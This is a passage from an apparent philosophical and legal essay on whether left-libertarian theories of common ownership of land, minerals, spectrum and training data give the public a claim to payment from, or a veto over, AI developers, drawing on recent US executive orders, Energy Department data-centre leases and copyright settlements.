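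Steiner says that people owe redress for "acquiring or retaining" too much, which covers both the first taker and a later holder. Charging the present holder makes sense for land, because the holder keeps other people off it year after year. Nobody retains gas once it has been burned. Metals are the difficult case, because the developer still has the copper, but as part of a machine.

There is a good reason to charge the miner rather than the developer. Suppose the miner sells the developer some copper for 100, of which 80 covers his costs, including a normal profit, and 20 is rent. If he had paid the 20 into Steiner's fund, he would still have charged 100, because rival buyers would still have paid that much. The developer therefore gained nothing from the miner's failure to pay. Since the price already included the 20, charging the developer for it would make him pay twice and let the miner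 keep what he owes the fund.

This argument is weaker when the miner has gone bankrupt or died. Either the public or whoever now has the copper must then bear the loss. A developer who knows Steiner's theory can hardly claim to have assumed that the miner had paid into the fund, because the fund does not exist. That weakens the objection that it might be unfair to charge an honest buyer. But the miner could just as fairly say that there was nowhere to send the money.

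Even if the debt did pass to each new owner of the copper, it would be small. The minerals in the $30 billion data centre contain about $142 million of rent on the main estimate, or roughly 0.5% of the capital cost. The developer could pay this once and clear his title. The debt would be larger if some of the copper came from old cables, as it may, because $1 left unpaid at 3% interest grows to about $19 in a century. But refiners melt scrap from many sources together, so nobody could work out whose debt came with which cable.

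A single payment by the first miner might not be enough. According to *An Essay on Rights [Book Review]*, Steiner's argument requires a radical redistribution of natural resources in each generation, with everyone receiving an equal share or its value on reaching adulthood, so a payment made in 1926 would do nothing for a woman who comes of age in 2026. This is another reason to charge the present holders of land, which outlasts its owners. It applies less clearly to the copper in a cable, since much of the cable's value comes from the people who mined, refined and shaped it.

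### An argument that covers almost everything

If unpaid debts for ore make the developer's title defective, they do the same to a hospital's title to its scanners and a cyclist's title to her bicycle. Nearly every artefact contains metal, or depends on fuel or land, that somebody took without paying. Steiner also requires valid title to everything that went into making an object, so one bad title among hundreds is enough to make the title to the finished object defective.

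Someone could accept that almost nobody has good title to anything, and Spafford holds a view close to this for other reasons. That would not help a public body justify taking control of the developer's chips, because its own offices and computers would have the same kind of history. The public body would need a better claim to the chips than the developer has, and a defect in the developer's title does not give it one.

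The alternative is that people keep their possessions and owe the public money. The developer would then owe money for his chips, as the hospital would for its scanners, and both amounts would depend only on the minerals in them. If the public collected from the largest debtors first, it would probably start with big landowners and oil companies.

Making ore into a chip does not by itself strengthen the public's claim on it. If the public had only a claim to payment for the copper in the ground, it has at most a claim to payment for that copper in the data centre. Tracing the data centre's materials back to the mine could support a public veto only if the public already had a veto there, as it would under joint ownership.

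A developer with a warehouse full of chips may not need new ore for years, so a public that could refuse only new mining would be too late to stop him. But if the miners never had the public's consent, the public might also claim a say over machines the developer already owns.

Even then, the veto probably would not survive the work that turned the ore into chips. Suppose a sculptor carves a statue from a block of marble without knowing that it was stolen. Making her pay for the marble would be fairer than giving her statue to the owner of the block. The case for payment is stronger when the raw material is worth very little compared with the finished product, as with the minerals in a data centre. But this excuse covers only marble she bought in good faith. If the owner tells her the block was stolen and she buys another from the same thief, she can no longer plead ignorance. Neither could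 a developer who kept buying chips after joint owners had refused their consent.

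## Conditions that public owners set on land, seabed minerals and spectrum

The law already treats a few natural resources as public, though no legal system treats all of them as joint property. The United States government owns large areas of land, an international treaty assigns the minerals of the deep seabed to mankind, and American law lets companies use radio frequencies without owning them. In each case a public body can charge for access to the resource and can also refuse it. These bodies mostly refuse access to prevent such things as pollution, foreign influence and radio interference. The closest any of them has come to using this power against danger from AI itself was a set of American rules for leasing federal land, which lasted about six months.

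### Executive Order 14141

On January 14, 2025, in his last week in office, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). It directed the Defense and Energy Departments each to look for at least three federal sites where companies could build frontier AI data centres. A data centre counted as "frontier" if a company could use it to develop a model that roughly matched or surpassed the state of the art at the time. This threshold would have risen with the state of the art, so unlike a fixed limit on land or energy, it would not have become obsolete when developers learned to build better models with less of either.

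Companies would compete for the sites. Each applicant had to describe the AI training it planned to do there and how it would keep the work secure, and the departments would weigh its safety and security measures along with its finances, its labour standards and its effect on local electricity prices. The winners would own their data centres but lease the ground. As far as their legal powers and the national interest allowed, the departments had to put ten sets of terms into the leases or related contracts. Four of these concerned AI models directly:

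- Evaluation: whoever owned or operated the data centre had to sign a memorandum of understanding with the AI Safety Institute, a government body that evaluated AI models. The memorandum would "facilitate collaborative research and evaluations" to assess national-security "or other significant risks".
- Security: lessees had to follow technical standards for protecting everything on the site, including model weights, the numerical parameters that a thief would need in order to copy a model.
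- Investors: lessees had to report who was financing the data centre and the models, and exclude anyone the departments objected to on national-security grounds.
- Government use: lessees had to cooperate in regular assessments of what their models meant for national security, and offer the government access to the models on terms at least as good as the market's.

Lessees also had to pay the fair market value of the land and cover the costs of environmental reviews, new transmission lines and the eventual removal of the buildings. The government therefore asked for both payment and a say in how lessees operated. Some of its demands had little to do with land. For example, lessees had to match their electricity use hour by hour with new clean power and plan to offer spare computing capacity to small firms. Developers who ran their own data centres also had to buy a share of their advanced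 chips from American factories or carry out a plan to qualify American-made chips for use in those centres.

The terms gave the government less say over AI risk than they appear to. A lessee had to help the institute evaluate its models, but none of the ten sets of terms named a level of risk at which the lessee would have to stop a training run, or let the government stop one because of an evaluation's findings. A company had to sign the memorandum to meet the government's terms, but it would not have broken them by then building an alarming model. The term on securing models against theft was stricter, since it required companies to adhere to the standards and not merely to cooperate.

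Even so, the evaluations could have been useful. On Vallentyne's account, people may restrain a developer beforehand only if his work really is dangerous, and the public usually knows much less than he does about whether it is. A landlord who insists on evaluations gets some evidence. If the results had been bad enough, the government could have used whatever other legal powers it had.

The evaluation term applied to any model that a company developed, acquired, modified, ran or stored at the site, so a developer who trained a model on private land would have brought it under the term by running a copy on federal land. A landlord can expect more influence over a buyer's conduct than an owner of copper ore can, because the ore is sold once, while the land is supplied continuously and its use can be made conditional on the tenant's behaviour. However, the landlord's influence over the model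 comes from the tenant's promise, which he can obtain only from a company that wants the site.

A public owner may also want the project too much to oversee it carefully. The same order set targets of starting construction by January 1, 2026, and reaching full capacity by the end of 2027, and one of its aims was to obtain AI for military and intelligence work. A government that hopes to use the most powerful models itself has a reason to overlook the dangers of building them.

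### Revocation and the leases since

On July 23, 2025, President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order by signing Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). In *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), the White House justified the revocation by objecting to "pages of DEI and climate requirements", but the revocation also removed the evaluation and security terms. The new order offers federal land, financial support and faster environmental reviews for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts, and sets no condition about evaluating AI models.

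Biden's order had been in force for 190 days when Trump revoked it. The Energy Department opened the first competition for its four chosen sites in September 2025, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's overview *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power*, so the companies that bid never faced the old terms. If companies had already signed leases containing those terms, revoking the order alone would not have removed the terms, because a lease is a contract. A public owner that wants lasting conditions is better off putting them in leases than in instructions to its own officials.

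All four sites have been used for nuclear work. The department offered 44,000 acres at Idaho National Laboratory, about 785 at a former uranium enrichment plant in Paducah, Kentucky, and about 245 at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and expected to lease 250 to 450 at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. It leases the land as is, and the companies must build, run and eventually dismantle everything on it.

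The Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025) invites bids to lease land at Oak Ridge and illustrates what a federal landlord now asks for. The government may enter the property at reasonable times, or at any time in an emergency, and may end the lease under conditions that the lease will define. The tenant needs written approval before subletting or using the lease as collateral. When the lease ends, the tenant must restore the site, unless the government chooses to keep the buildings, without paying for them.

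The department chooses between bidders mainly on their financial capability and the return they offer the government. The general requirements contain nothing like the memorandum on evaluations, but the government may add other requirements and negotiates each lease separately, so it could still ask for evaluations.

Two of the existing requirements might conceivably cover a dangerous training run. The tenant may use the property only for purposes the government has expressly permitted, and may not do anything there that adversely affects "the adequate protection of the health and safety" of the workforce, the community or the government. An official who believed a training run could kill people might cite the second rule. The tenant would reply that the government leased the land for AI work, and that the rule is about activities unsuited to a nuclear site. This reply would be reasonable,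 since the request gives "security and operational incompatibility" as the reason for the prohibition.

The rules on foreign influence are much stricter. Bidders must be American companies under majority American ownership and control. They must disclose their foreign connections and, throughout the lease, report any relevant change within 15 business days. The department keeps reviewing the risk and may demand changes or end the lease if it finds a serious risk that can't be reduced enough. Nobody can appeal its decision. At present the department uses this procedure only to check who controls the tenant, but it would also be a good template for managing the risks of dangerous AI. The department could require the tenant to report new models, review them throughout the lease, and end the lease if a model proved too dangerous.

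The department also requires a bond to pay for clearing the site. An insurer can easily provide this bond, unlike one against a worldwide disaster, but it protects only the landlord's own land.

In July 2026 the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease at Savannah River for a one-gigawatt data centre. MeriTalk's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center Project* reports that the selection is not a final award and that the project still needs permits and reviews of its safety and security. Later that month the department picked the investment firm Brookfield to develop a $100 billion complex at Paducah. Even at the price per acre that Cloverleaf got for its site with secured power, all 785 acres at Paducah would cost about $83 million, less than 0.1% of the complex's $100 billion.

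Neither Amentum nor Brookfield is a frontier AI developer. According to WTOP News' *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant into an AI data* (2026), Brookfield was still in talks with commercial partners about who would use the space. A landlord who wants a say over AI models therefore has to bind the tenant's customers as well as the tenant. Biden's order did this by covering every model that anyone ran at the site. The rule on subletting at Oak Ridge might serve the same purpose, because the department could withhold approval until the AI company accepted conditions. But a developer that only bought computing time from the tenant could argue that it was a customer, not a subtenant.

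### Seabed minerals

The law comes closest to joint ownership in its treatment of the deep seabed. Article 136 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) makes the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, and its minerals, "the common heritage of mankind". Under article 137, no state, company or person may appropriate any part of this seabed, and all rights in its resources belong to mankind as a whole. The International Seabed Authority, an organisation of the treaty's member states, acts on mankind's behalf, although whether states can speak for humanity is open to doubt.

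Parts of this seabed are covered with polymetallic nodules, lumps of rock that contain manganese, nickel, cobalt and copper. AI developers need copper for cables and transformers, but mines on land already supply it, so they could easily do without the seabed. The treaty is mainly useful here as an example of how a public owner with the power to refuse might work.

A company that wants to mine the international seabed needs a contract with the International Seabed Authority and the sponsorship of a member state. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea also calls for the financial benefits to be shared equitably. Companies exploring for nodules already pay fees, but by the end of its 2025 session the Authority had not adopted the commercial mining regulations that would set royalties.

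The Authority acts for mankind, but it cannot refuse miners as freely as an ordinary landowner can. Under Annex III of the treaty, it must approve a mining plan that meets its requirements unless another company already has the area, the Authority has closed the area to protect the marine environment, or approval would give one state's companies too much. It therefore cannot reject a plan because it objects to the miner's customers. It can, however, order miners to suspend work that threatens serious harm to the marine environment.

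Under Annex III, the miner also owns the minerals once they are recovered. The Authority could stop a company from lifting a nodule, but it has no control over the nodule's copper after the company has sold it to a cable factory. The treaty reserves the seabed for peaceful purposes, but this restricts activity on the seabed, not later uses of its metals. If the member states wanted to keep dangerous AI developers from buying the copper, they would have to trace it through refineries that mix metal from many mines.

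The United States has never joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Its Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980 treats mining as one of the freedoms of the high seas, like fishing, and disclaims any American ownership of the deep seabed. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) can still give a company exclusive rights to a mining area, but those rights bind only other Americans and people from countries with a reciprocal arrangement. NOAA must refuse a permit for mining that would significantly harm the environment or pose an inordinate risk to life at sea, but the Act does not tell it to consider how the metals will be used.

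In April 2025 Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining permits, in Executive Order 14285. Within a week the American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied to mine nodules in the Pacific without a contract from the International Seabed Authority, whose secretary-general objected. In January 2026 NOAA sped up the process by letting companies apply for exploration and commercial mining together.

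The two legal positions are incompatible and roughly match the philosophical ones. Under the treaty, a miner needs the consent of mankind's agent. Under the American statute, nobody owns the nodules, so a company needs only its own government's permission. Trump's order also asked officials to consider whether countries could share the benefits of mining in international waters. Such a scheme would resemble Steiner's fund, because everyone might receive some money but nobody outside the United States could stop an American company from mining.

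### Spectrum and Coase's objection

Ground-based AI hardly depends on radio spectrum. Copper and optical cables connect the chips inside a data centre, and optical cables connect the data centre to the rest of the world. Data usually travels by radio only at the end, when a customer's phone or laptop receives the answer through a mobile network or a wireless router. If the government banned AI companies from using any radio frequency, they could still train the same models and deliver them by cable.

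American spectrum rules clearly separate use from ownership. Section 301 of the Communications Act of 1934 provides for the use of radio channels, "but not the ownership thereof", under limited-term licences. Applicants must waive any claim to a frequency based on previous use, which rules out the argument that the first person to use a natural resource can come to own it. Under section 309, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) may grant a licence only if it would serve "the public interest, convenience, and necessity".

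For decades the FCC gave spectrum licences away. Since Congress authorised auctions in 1993, companies have paid the government more than $200 billion for licences. One stated purpose of the auctions is to recover for the public part of the value of the "public spectrum resource". But the law authorising them forbids the FCC to count expected revenue as a reason why a use of a frequency is in the public interest. The FCC is supposed to decide what the public interest requires before it collects the money. This discourages it from using its control of licences to obtain a better price, as Cohen's Infirm did with his veto.

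The economist Ronald Coase attacked the older system in *The Federal Communications Commission* (1959). Officials defended licensing on the ground that frequencies are scarce and that broadcasters would drown one another out without it. Coase replied that land is also scarce, and that people would get in one another's way on it if nobody had exclusive rights, yet nobody thinks officials must therefore choose who uses each plot. He argued that the solution in both cases is to define the rights clearly and let people buy and sell them.

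He gave the example of a newly discovered cave. The law has to decide whether it belongs to the person who found it, the owner of the land at its entrance or the owner of the land above it. A bank may want the cave for storing records, a gas company for storing gas and a farmer for growing mushrooms. In a working market, it will go to whichever of them will pay the most, no matter who owns it.

Coase's argument for letting the market decide how a resource is used is attractive to AI developers. If the government sold its land outright, a site would go to an AI company whenever AI was the most profitable use, and the public would have the money but no further say. The argument is convincing when a mushroom grower outbids a bank and a gas company for a cave, because the losing bidders lose only the cave and can look for another. It is much less convincing when the winning bidder might harm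 people who never took part in the auction.

In the same article, Coase himself accepted that when smoke affects many people, bargaining might be so difficult that special regulations would work better. A training run that endangered everyone would be an extreme case of the same problem. So the best-known argument for selling public resources to the highest bidder allows for restrictions on dangerous uses, but it bases them on the number of people at risk and the difficulty of bargaining, not on who owns the resource.

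The FCC licenses spectrum in the "public interest", but this does not let it refuse a licence for any reason that would benefit the public. The Supreme Court held in *NAACP v. Federal Power Commission* (1976) that such words in a regulatory statute take their meaning from the statute's purposes and do not give an agency general authority to promote the public welfare. The FCC would therefore have to connect an AI's danger with communications before it could refuse the company a licence on that ground. This would be hard to do for a training run that sends its data through cables inside a building rather than over the air.

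### Data centres in orbit

Spectrum would matter more if developers moved their data centres into space. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the FCC for permission to launch up to a million solar-powered satellites that would work as data centres. They would exchange most of their data by laser, but SpaceX would also use radio to control them. An American company needs an FCC licence to operate a satellite by radio, so the FCC could stop such a project by refusing the licence, a power it does not have over a data centre in Texas.

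The FCC can block a satellite by refusing it a licence, but its usual concerns are interference with other users and debris in orbit. Refusing a licence because of the danger of the AI models on board would be new, and the company could object that this has nothing to do with the purposes of the Communications Act.

A developer operating in orbit would remain subject to government control. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty (1967) requires states to authorise and continuously supervise the activities of private companies in space. Article II forbids any nation to appropriate outer space. The result resembles common use, since a company may put a satellite in an orbit but cannot acquire the orbit. Vallentyne's proviso on use would still apply, because a million satellites could leave later arrivals with too little room even if their operator never claimed to own any orbit.

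### Moving to private land

Conditions in a federal lease bind only developers who want federal land. A developer who dislikes them can lease from another landowner, which is simpler than building in orbit. Cloverleaf sold its site privately, and developers have many other sites to choose from.

A public landlord can demand less when developers have good private sites to choose from. Suppose a federal site is worth 50 more to a developer than the best private one, perhaps because it already has power lines and he can start building sooner. He will accept evaluations that cost him 10, but he will leave if a condition costs him 60. If the government forbids a training run that is worth 500 to him, he will leave and do the same run on private land. The landlord can therefore influence how he works, but has little chance of stopping the run.

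A regulator does not have this problem. In August 2026, for example, there was a pause on connecting data centres to the electricity grid in Texas. A developer could own his site outright and still be unable to connect. The pause did not depend on public ownership of the land or on his agreement. The main difference between the two kinds of power is that a regulator's rules bind everyone within its legal reach, rather than only those who accept conditions in return for a resource, as an owner's do.

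The Texas pause shows that a regulator can restrict data centres on private land without targeting the danger of AI. A pause on grid connections affects a data centre that streams films as much as one that trains frontier models, and it has less effect on a developer who generates his own electricity, as Stargate Abilene does at first.

Regulators also need legal authority to act, and usually have to give reasons that a court can examine. The Energy Department, acting as a landlord, has more freedom. In its Oak Ridge request, it reserved the right to reject every bid and cancel the competition at its sole discretion. It could presumably have turned down a developer on suspicion alone, as the barn owner could turn away the firework maker. Public owners do not always have this freedom, as the Seabed Authority's duty to approve plans shows.

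The two powers can apply to the same project. At Paducah, Brookfield needs a lease from the Energy Department, and the power supply agreement needs approval from Kentucky's utility regulators. The powers can also strengthen each other. If regulators make private sites harder to connect, a federal site with its own power supply becomes more valuable, and the government can attach stricter conditions without losing developers. If the federal site's advantage in the example rose from 50 to 100, the developer would accept the condition that costs him 60.

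A national owner may also use its land to get around local regulators. The Society of Environmental Journalists' notice *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026) describes officials turning to federal land partly to overcome growing local opposition to data centres. Part of the land on offer at Oak Ridge lies within the city, but the city's zoning rules do not apply to it because it is federal property. Residents own a tiny share of that land as American citizens, but public ownership has left them with less say than they would have over a data centre on private land, which they might have been able to block through the city council.

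A landlord's conditions might still affect work on private land in two ways. The first is that a developer typically runs the same model in many data centres, so a condition on every model that runs at a federal site can apply to one trained elsewhere. The developer can avoid the condition by keeping the model off federal land, but may prefer to have it evaluated if he needs the capacity.

The other is to keep some rights when selling land. Under the Stock-Raising Homestead Act of 1916, settlers in the American West could acquire ranches from the federal government, but the government kept the minerals underneath. It could in principle also have kept a right to forbid dangerous uses of the surface, and that right would not have passed to later buyers. The government had no reason to think of AI in 1916, and to regain rights over land it has sold, it would now have to buy them or use its powers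 as a government.

On the joint-ownership view, nobody may appropriate land without everyone's consent, so private landowners never had good title. Moving from a federal site to a private one makes no moral difference, because the developer needs the same permission for both. On Steiner's view the move does matter, since a private owner who has paid for holding more than his equal share may use his land without asking. Existing law is much closer to Steiner on this point, except that it doesn't make the owner pay into a global fund. A government that wants to stop a dangerous training run on private land therefore has to act as a regulator, which it could do even if it owned no land.

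## Whether training data is a shared resource

Left-libertarians define natural resources as things that no one made, such as land, seabed minerals and radio frequencies. Training data consists of text, images and records of behaviour that people produced, so by this definition it is an artefact, and the rules for sharing natural resources do not cover it. Steiner counts genetic information as a natural resource because no person created it, but that reason does not apply to an encyclopedia entry, which a person wrote.

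Self-ownership seems to imply that a writer owns her text, because she produced it with her own labour. A developer would then need her consent to use it, which gives her a stronger right than most left-libertarians give the public over land. But the rest of the public would have no share in that right.

Even the writer's claim is open to question. A developer who downloads a poem from a website has a physical impact on somebody else's server but not on the poet or her notebook, so in Vallentyne's sense he has used neither the poet nor the notebook. She can fully own herself and the notebook without owning every copy of the poem. To control the copies, she needs a further right, such as copyright, which limits what other people may do with their own paper and computers. Libertarians have long disagreed about whether such a right is justified.

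### Abandoned texts

According to Vallentyne, almost all libertarians treat abandoned artefacts like natural resources. If a man leaves a chair by the road because he no longer wants it, it stops being his and returns to the commons. If people have abandoned much of what is on the internet, that material might belong to everyone.

People do not abandon their posts by letting anyone read them, just as a farmer does not give up her field by letting walkers cross it. Many people who post online have also handed their rights to someone else. *Collective ownership of AI* (Furendal 2024) describes how Stack Overflow, a forum where programmers have answered one another's questions since 2008, sold AI developers access to the answers. When some contributors complained, the company pointed to a clause in its terms of service that made their posts its property. If the clause is valid, the company owns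 the posts and they are not in the commons.

Old texts are better candidates for a shared resource. On Steiner's choice theory, a dead author has no rights, because she can no longer enforce or waive them. But she may have sold or given her rights to someone still alive. An untraceable author may still care about her work, so a developer cannot treat a text as abandoned just because he failed to find her.

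If a text is abandoned, the public gains very little. Under Vallentyne's liability rule, anyone may use what is in the commons without asking permission. Proving that a million old web pages are abandoned would therefore remove any veto their authors had without giving the public one. The public would have at most a claim to payment, and the payment might be zero.

### Copying and taking

Economists call a good non-rival if one person's use does not reduce what is available to others. Text that can be copied, such as an encyclopedia, is non-rival. A developer who copies it leaves everyone else with the same text, whereas one who fences an acre of land leaves them an acre less. Copying therefore seems to satisfy the Lockean proviso, which requires the developer to leave enough and as good for others.

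Furendal considers this objection using a comparison with a river. A company that builds a hydroelectric plant owns the electricity, but the water flows on and others can build plants too. Competitive value gives a similar result. The exclusive right to an old novel might sell for a good price at auction, but a developer who only copies the novel claims no such right, and nobody will pay for a copy that anyone may make for free.

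Calling data a commons can even help developers. Botero Arcila's *Who Owns Generative AI Training Data?* treats the fact that data is non-rival as a reason to make more of it safely available for re-use. A commons in this sense is open to everyone, including AI companies.

One reply is that maintaining data is rival even though copying it is not. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, takes this point from Charlotte Hess and Elinor Ostrom, who studied knowledge as a commons. Somebody has to check a dataset, document it, host it and defend its licence, and an editor who spends an hour on one article cannot spend it on another.

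AI has made this work harder. *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (Williams, 2026) reports that Wikipedia now prohibits nearly all contributions written with the help of language models, because so many were unacceptable. In October 2025, arXiv, an online archive of research papers, tightened its rules on computer science review articles after receiving many poor ones, and it has also limited how often people can submit papers. The volunteers who maintain free software have to deal with large numbers of worthless proposed changes. By one count that Williams cites, journals published more than 10,000 untrustworthy biomedical articles in 2025.

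These examples show that reviewers have more rubbish to remove, which is a burden on a shared resource, but not that fewer people contribute or that readers have less to read. They are also a stronger objection to releasing AI tools than to copying the data. A developer who trained a model on all of Wikipedia and never released it would cause none of this trouble. One who released a model could cause just as much even if he had paid for all of its training data.

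Furendal replies to the river comparison by arguing that developers are taking the data at a uniquely good moment. Human writing online is still abundant and costs little to collect, but it won't stay that way. Vipra (2025) notes in *AI automation is enclosure* that Reddit and Twitter have already put up technical barriers to data mining. Furendal expects AI-generated text to crowd out human writing and to take away the income of news sites, whose journalists wrote some of the best training material. Models trained on the output of other models may get worse, so AI-generated text may not replace human writing as training data. The good data from before about 2022 will still exist, but people may stop adding to it.

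When a site closes, later users find less than earlier ones did, much as later miners find less ore near the surface. The proviso could count this as a loss. But if the site blocks only automated data collection, the losers are mostly rival developers. Ordinary readers lose something only if the site closes to them too.

Left-libertarians have a harder time objecting when contributors stop writing. They hold that each person owns herself, so nobody had a right to a contributor's next article. If a journalist quits because chatbots have taken her readers, the public loses something valuable that it never owned. If the public did own her future work, she would wrong it by retiring early.

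The comparison with the enclosure of English common land therefore has limits. Vipra reports that 8.9% of all land in England was enclosed between 1793 and 1815, and that a long series of land values suggests enclosure brought a net efficiency gain of at most 3 or 4%. Landowners took a great deal from the commoners for a small improvement. The commoners complained that they could no longer graze their animals, whereas Williams accepts that AI developers, on a narrow view, leave the existing commons untouched. Williams still calls what the developers do theft, because they turn common wealth into private gain on an enormous scale. That argument is too quick, because a lawyer who learned her trade from library books and grew rich has also turned common wealth into private gain without stealing anything.

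### Patterns and the open sea

A model depends less on any particular sentence than on the regularities that run through millions of them. Risse (2021), in *Data as Collectively Generated Patterns*, proposes thinking of data as such patterns instead of comparing it to oil, labour or intellectual property.

Treating the patterns in a language as the resource avoids part of the difficulty about self-ownership. Suppose thousands of people wear a path across a meadow over many years. They made the path, so it is an artefact, but none of them can claim it as the product of her own labour. The patterns in a language are similar, since no single writer made it likely that "thunder" would appear near "lightning".

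It is unclear whether the patterns in training data belong to everyone. If people own these patterns because they created them collectively, those who contributed nothing have no share. An AI developer would then owe something to people who write and post online, but nothing to a farmer who has never used the internet. Anyone who wants to include the farmer needs a different reason for shared ownership.

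*Data as Social Facts* (Risse, 2023) develops an account of collective ownership that draws on Hugo Grotius, the seventeenth-century Dutch jurist who argued that no state could own the high seas. Nobody may close the sea to others. It is a better comparison for data than land is, because sailing, like copying, doesn't use up the resource.

By itself, though, the freedom of the seas gives the public no right to demand payment or refuse access. A captain needs no permission to cross the Atlantic and owes nobody a toll. Under the same rule of common use, developers could learn whatever patterns they liked. The rule would restrict them only if they tried to stop others from learning the same patterns, for example by buying exclusive access to a large archive.

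Collective ownership could require more than this. Olsthoorn reports in *Common ownership of the earth and the social contract* that Risse thinks co-owners of the earth should have an equal opportunity to satisfy their basic needs, to the extent that this depends on collectively owned resources. If the same standard applied to data, a hospital might have a claim to patterns in medical records that it needed to treat patients. A developer could make any amount of money and still meet the standard, as long as he left everyone able to meet their basic needs. This claim is weaker than Steiner's equal share, and it gives nobody a veto over a training run.

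### A rent on data

Vipra starts from Thomas Paine's *Agrarian Justice* (1797). Paine believed the earth in its natural state was the common property of humanity. A farmer who improves a field owns the improvement and the crops, but he cannot improve the field without occupying it, so he owes everyone else a ground rent. Paine wanted to collect this rent through a 10% charge on property when its owner died. A national fund would then pay everyone a lump sum at 21 and a yearly income from 50.

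In Vipra's version, AI developers enclose people's capacity to earn a living by thinking. If AI can do most intellectual work more cheaply than people can, workers will have nothing left to sell. Vipra doubts some of the developers' claims about what AI can do, but assumes they are true to see what would follow. Developers would pay a "data rent", a fixed charge for each gigabyte they use to train a model. The money would go into a fund that could be spent only on a basic income. Data stands in for intellectual capacity because almost everyone produces some of it and officials can identify the point at which a developer uses it. Developers would owe the rent whether or not they made a profit, and people who produced more data would not receive more money.

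Vipra leaves the rate to a democratic decision, but the scheme's effects depend almost entirely on that rate. Suppose that ten developers a year each train a model on 60,000 gigabytes of text. The fund would have to charge about $13,300 a gigabyte, or $800 million per model, to pay each of the world's eight billion people $1. Paying them $100 each would require a charge of $80 billion per model, more than twice the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre. Developers would presumably respond by training fewer models or using less data.

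Gigabytes are also a poor measure of what developers take. A developer would pay the same charge for one gigabyte whether it held more than a thousand novels or about an hour of video. Vipra suggests that officials could estimate how much data a developer used from the computing power used in training, but they would also need to know the model's size. Kasy (2026) explains in *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI* that computing power depends roughly on the size of the model multiplied by the number of training steps, so a large model trained briefly may need as much computing power as a small one trained for a long time.

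The more serious problem for a left-libertarian is Vipra's premise that economically relevant intellectual capacity is the common property of all humanity. Self-ownership implies the opposite. Vallentyne thinks that full self-owners own their minds as well as their bodies, though he admits it is unclear what this means. A translator who loses her job to a chatbot keeps her skill but loses her customers. She would also lose them if a better translator moved to town, and nobody thinks the newcomer would owe her rent.

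Paine's scheme could still work if the data itself were a shared resource, since it separates what a developer adds from what was already there. But it would entitle the public only to payment. Vipra suggests that charging rent for data might discourage harmful uses of it, as a tax on currency trading might discourage speculation, but a developer who could afford the rent could still train any model they liked.

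### What one contributor can obtain

Furendal first considers the simpler idea that developers should buy licences from the people who made the data. He thinks this could work for professional artists. Greg Rutkowski, for example, posted many fantasy pictures online with detailed descriptions, and image generators became noticeably good at imitating him. Developers could identify his work and pay him for it. Adobe has already paid people for short videos of everyday actions such as opening a door.

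The idea works much less well for the data people generate through everyday activity online. The first problem Furendal raises is that one person's data is practically worthless, because the value comes from combining it with everyone else's. People who sell their data through intermediary companies typically earn only $5 to $15 a month.

A formula that Kasy discusses shows how little one person matters. Researchers at Google DeepMind estimated that a language model's average prediction error is

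L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

where N is the size of the model, D is the amount of training data, and E, A and B are constants. The last term is the part of the error that more data would remove. If 100 million people each supply the same amount of data and one of them withdraws, this term rises by about three parts in a billion. The developer would never notice, and would have no reason to pay her anything to stay.

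That does not make the data worthless as a whole. Williams cites an estimate that training material would be the most expensive part of a language model if developers had to pay people to produce it. But the cost of producing something again differs from what others lose when somebody copies it. For example, manufacturing the air in a valley would be very expensive, but a person who breathes some of it owes nothing.

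Furendal's second problem is that the contracts are incomplete. Economists call a contract complete if it covers everything that might happen, and few agreements between websites and their users come close. Somebody who answered a programming question on Stack Overflow in 2008 agreed to the terms of service, but she could not have known that a company would later sell her answer to train AI, and she could reasonably say that she never agreed to that.

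Furendal therefore prefers to treat data as a collective resource. This also lets him include earlier generations, whose writing and discoveries developers rely on but who cannot sign licences. In his view, people are then owed compensation because they own the data in common, not because they wrote any of it, so the farmer without internet access would qualify. But people made the data, so a left-libertarian needs an argument that it is commonly owned. Furendal concludes that his argument supports only fair compensation. A basic income or a grant to every young adult might be enough, and the developers could stay in private hands.

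### The Anthropic settlement

Individual makers have won the largest sum so far, through copyright law. In September 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, agreed to pay about $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a class action over books. Williams estimates that the people who built the commons can currently expect only a few billion dollars in total, most of it from this case.

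The $1.5 billion settlement covered roughly half a million books, or about $3,000 a book before legal fees, and many authors had to share the money with their publishers. If the same sum had been divided among all of humanity, each person would have received about 19 cents. An author with a registered copyright therefore received far more than she would have as a co-owner of a data commons, while someone who had written ten thousand forum posts received nothing.

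Anthropic paid because it had downloaded the books from pirate libraries. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup had ruled that training a model on books was fair use, which copyright law allows without the author's permission, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Under his ruling, a developer could buy one copy of a novel, scan it and train on it without asking the novelist. Other courts need not agree with him, but the writers who sued gained no say over training.

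In its settlement with the authors, Anthropic agreed to pay them for the way it had obtained copies of their books and to destroy the pirated files, but it did not have to withdraw any model. The agreement dealt only with past conduct, so it neither licensed the company to use the books in future nor gave the authors a new power to forbid it.

Licensing deals give publishers somewhat more control, since they can refuse to sign. According to Vipra, OpenAI offered some news publishers as little as $1 million a year. But a publisher's refusal matters only if the developer needs a license to use the material lawfully, and it affects only that publisher's articles.

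### Commons with their own rules

Some bodies of data are more like English common land than wild nature. Locke treated this land as an exception, which nobody could enclose without the other commoners' consent. Garrido-Merchán emphasises Ostrom's distinction between a resource open to anybody and a commons that a defined community manages under its own rules. Ostrom found many community-managed fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that had lasted for centuries.

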